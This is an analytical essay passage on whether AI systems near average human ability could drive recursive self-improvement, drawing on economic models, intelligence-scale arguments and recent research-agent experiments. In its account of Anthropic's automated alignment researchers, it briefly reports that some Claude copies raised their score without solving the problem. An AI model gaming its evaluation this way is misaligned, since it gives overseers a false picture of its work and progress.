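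One related argument does start at human level. Suppose that AI systems design computer chips and double their speed every two years of working time. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

for an unlimited number of doublings, although Chalmers notes that physics would stop the process at some point. But the designers in this example have to be as good as the engineers who made chips faster in the past. An average adult who couldn't design a chip in two years probably couldn't design one in two hundred without being taught, so running such a mind a hundred times faster wouldn't start the process.

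Even very able systems might not set off an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's argument for one relies on the proportionality thesis, that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits that returns might diminish. If a 10% increase in intelligence led to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain over all generations would be only about 21%. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack enough support.

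### Whether improvement needs more than average ability

Human researchers regularly improve AI systems without being superhuman, so it is too strong to claim that a system would need "hyperhuman" ability to start improving itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) attributes this claim to some critics. If it were true, we would already need a superhuman system to get one.

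Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought there was a critical level of complexity for machines that build other machines. A machine below this level would build something simpler than itself, while one above it could build something more complex. If AI research has a similar threshold, which nobody has measured, it could easily lie between the ability of an average adult and that of a trained researcher.

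Chalmers says the process could in principle begin with a system far below human level, provided it was good at designing better systems. He also restates his argument without the word "intelligence", so that it requires only some ability, such as programming, that can be used to build systems with more of the same ability. On this version of the argument, a system that was average or worse at most things could improve itself if it was an excellent programmer.

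### What copying and speed add

People who expect a lot from human-level AI reply that software has advantages no person has. Yampolskiy's list includes working without breaks, absorbing all published research, making instant copies, and sharing memories and skills between copies.

Sharing skills may be the most important of these for a system of ordinary ability. If one person needs 2,000 hours to learn to debug training runs, a thousand people need two million. A company would have to train an AI model only once, however long that took, and could then copy it. So the shortage of time that keeps many people out of machine learning would hardly matter.

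A system can also speed up the work without doing all of it. Yampolskiy describes teams of people and AI in which human scientists use each generation of software to help build the next. He calls this "indirect" improvement because the scientists don't become more able. An AI system of fairly ordinary ability could join such a team by running tests or fixing common bugs, just as labellers with no research training contributed to ImageNet.

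### When more copies stop helping

Copies of a model also share its limits. If a model consistently fails to identify faulty training data as the cause of a strange result, a thousand copies will probably fail too. Copies can give different answers because models write partly by chance, but they tend to make the same kinds of mistake because they have all had the same training, whereas a thousand people would at least have had different experiences.

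Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises economic models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

He proposes a model in which research consists of many different tasks. AI can do some of them, people have to do the rest, and neglecting one kind of task holds back the others. With unlimited copies of the AI, research output could rise to at most

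(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers produce alone. Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on some tasks makes up for less on others. With Tadepalli's value for σ, 0.61, the limits are as follows.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Most that unlimited copies could multiply research output by |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 5.9 |
| 75% | 35 |
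| 90% | about 370 |

Copies of a system that could do only a quarter of the tasks would help, but they would soon reach the limit. Doubling output is still a large gain for a company, so a system can be very valuable well before it can do everything human employees do. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model leads to a similar limit on discoveries.

The share of tasks that AI systems can do grows as they improve. In Tadepalli's model, research keeps accelerating by itself only if this share grows fast enough and each chip also does more and more automated work. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, which used data on recent progress. This result leaves the question largely open, and he stresses that estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, which could slow progress further.

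The first-year students are also a slightly unfair example, because some of them would be good researchers after ten years, while a copied model won't retain what it learns from its work unless somebody trains it further or gives it a way to do so.

### How wide the human range is

The gap between an average adult and a leading researcher matters less if AI systems cross it quickly. If they crossed it in a day, what they could do while only as able as an average person would hardly matter.

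*My Childhood Role Model*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known argument that the gap in intelligence between ordinary people and geniuses is small. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, draws a scale of intelligence with a mouse and a chimpanzee near the left, then a "village idiot" and Einstein almost together, and a long empty stretch to the right. He reasons that the two humans' brains have the same parts and differ only by minor genetic "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain has a very different design. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far to the right.

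Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, thinks the similarity of human brains is very weak evidence about how hard it is to build a cleverer machine. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard of rocket cars that look the same. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour, and others barely move because something in them is broken. Someone building a car from scratch shouldn't expect it to reach rocket speed soon after it passes the slowest of these, because even the slow cars contain nearly all the design work of the fast ones, and the new car doesn't.

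People may vary in ability because harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually. If so, they would vary even if improving on the best human brain were extremely hard. Grace adds that the brain of somebody who has just died closely resembles a living one despite the difference in intelligence, so when computers surpass one of two similar brains, it need not be a sign of rapid progress towards surpassing the other.

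AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes how well a mind performs from how much work it takes to build a machine that performs as well. Two people could be close on one measure and far apart on the other. The only direct evidence about this work comes from tasks that computers have already mastered, and AI Impacts estimates how long some of these took.

| Task | Range crossed | Time |
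|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising ImageNet photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

These times are much longer than the single day that Yudkowsky's diagram might suggest. But they are for narrow tasks, the range for photographs is much smaller than the others, and researchers had faster computers and more money for the later tasks.

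Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, was convinced first by Yudkowsky's argument and then by Grace's data, and looked for ways to reconcile them. One possibility is that our brains are badly suited to chess. He compares a chess player to a child whose powerful computer runs only Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. A weak player would then be using very little of the brain's power, and a computer could beat that player without being close to human level in general. Alexander saw a problem with this explanation. Driving should suit our brains well, yet self-driving cars had also spent a long time between the worst and best human drivers.

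He also considered that the range of human intelligence might be enormous. On an invented scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that reached the chimpanzee's level in five years and kept the same pace would take another 25 years to get from the average person to Einstein. So a village idiot could be far above a chimpanzee without being close to Einstein.

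### What progress since 2023 has shown

Language models have been in or near the human range for several years. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Its estimate is about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, tested three years later. Sixteen hours is about the longest that METR's tasks can reliably measure. The estimate has therefore doubled at least eight times, or once every four or five months.

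This looks more like fast, steady growth than a sudden leap from average to brilliant. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance. He thinks models arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1.

His defenders reply that the diagram was mainly about how much room there is above Einstein, which recent progress hasn't tested. They add that language models learn first from human writing, which may take them quickly to the level of a typical writer and then slow their progress, because there is much less text by people like Einstein. A system that learned in another way might not slow down there. They also argue that a few years is very little time compared with the seventy that AI researchers needed to get this far.

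AI systems go through a period when they are useful for research but worse than the best researchers. Forecasters can therefore look at what such systems have contributed.

### What research agents have contributed

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small program called autoresearch. An AI agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and checks its error on text the model hasn't seen. If the error has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else.

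Karpathy left the agent running for about two days on training code he had already tuned himself. He reported that it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. When an agent keeps whatever scores best out of hundreds of attempts, some apparent improvements will be due to luck, but Karpathy checked that these also worked in a larger model.

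Most of this work took patience. If each change needed 20 minutes of a person's attention, 700 changes would take almost six working weeks. A well-trained person of fairly ordinary ability might be able to make many of them, though they would probably think of worse changes than an agent that has read most of the published research.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, nine copies of Claude, worked on a less routine task. They looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, a problem in AI safety. By Anthropic's account, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve when trained on correct answers. The copies of Claude closed 97% after about 800 hours of combined work. However, their best method brought no clear improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial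 models, and some copies found ways to raise their score without solving the problem.

In both projects, the agents could use a score to check their progress. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed most of that feedback. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the results fit the evidence from *TASTE* that models are worse than experienced researchers at judging proposals.

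AI companies report much more success, but they measure it themselves and in different ways. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. The same month, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026). The system carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. As Tadepalli complains, there is no agreed measure of how far AI research has been automated, so outsiders can't combine or compare these figures.

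The agents' record so far supports a modest version of the original argument. Systems less capable than the best researchers can already improve AI systems, particularly when someone has chosen the problem and a quick test separates good changes from bad ones. None of these projects shows that such systems could keep improving AI for years without anyone directing them.

### Why agents don't settle the human question

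Even if an agent with mediocre judgment can improve a training program, a person of average intelligence may not be able to, because the agent has learned from far more text. Developers train large models on trillions of words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 23,000 years to read a single trillion. An agent that suggests a good change to a learning rate may be recalling something similar from a paper that hardly anybody has read.

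If knowledge can make up for weaker reasoning, that is mildly encouraging for an average person who trains for years in one narrow area, but it doesn't show how much they would have to learn or whether they could learn it.

Agents also do badly at some things that most people find easy. Game-playing programs typically need far more games than a person does to reach the same standard, although researchers have had little reason to fix this because simulated games are easy to run in large numbers. In 2017, Slate Star Codex described self-driving cars as reacting faster than human drivers but coping worse with ice or with animals running into the road. Such a car can have the same accident rate as an average driver but different strengths and weaknesses.

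*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether we can rank humans and AI systems on a single scale of intelligence. Without such a scale, it makes little sense to say that an agent has reached the average human's level in general. We can still compare them at a particular job. An agent that tries 700 changes to a training program in two days is far better at that job than an average adult, but it may be worse than an experienced electrician at judging advice on wiring.
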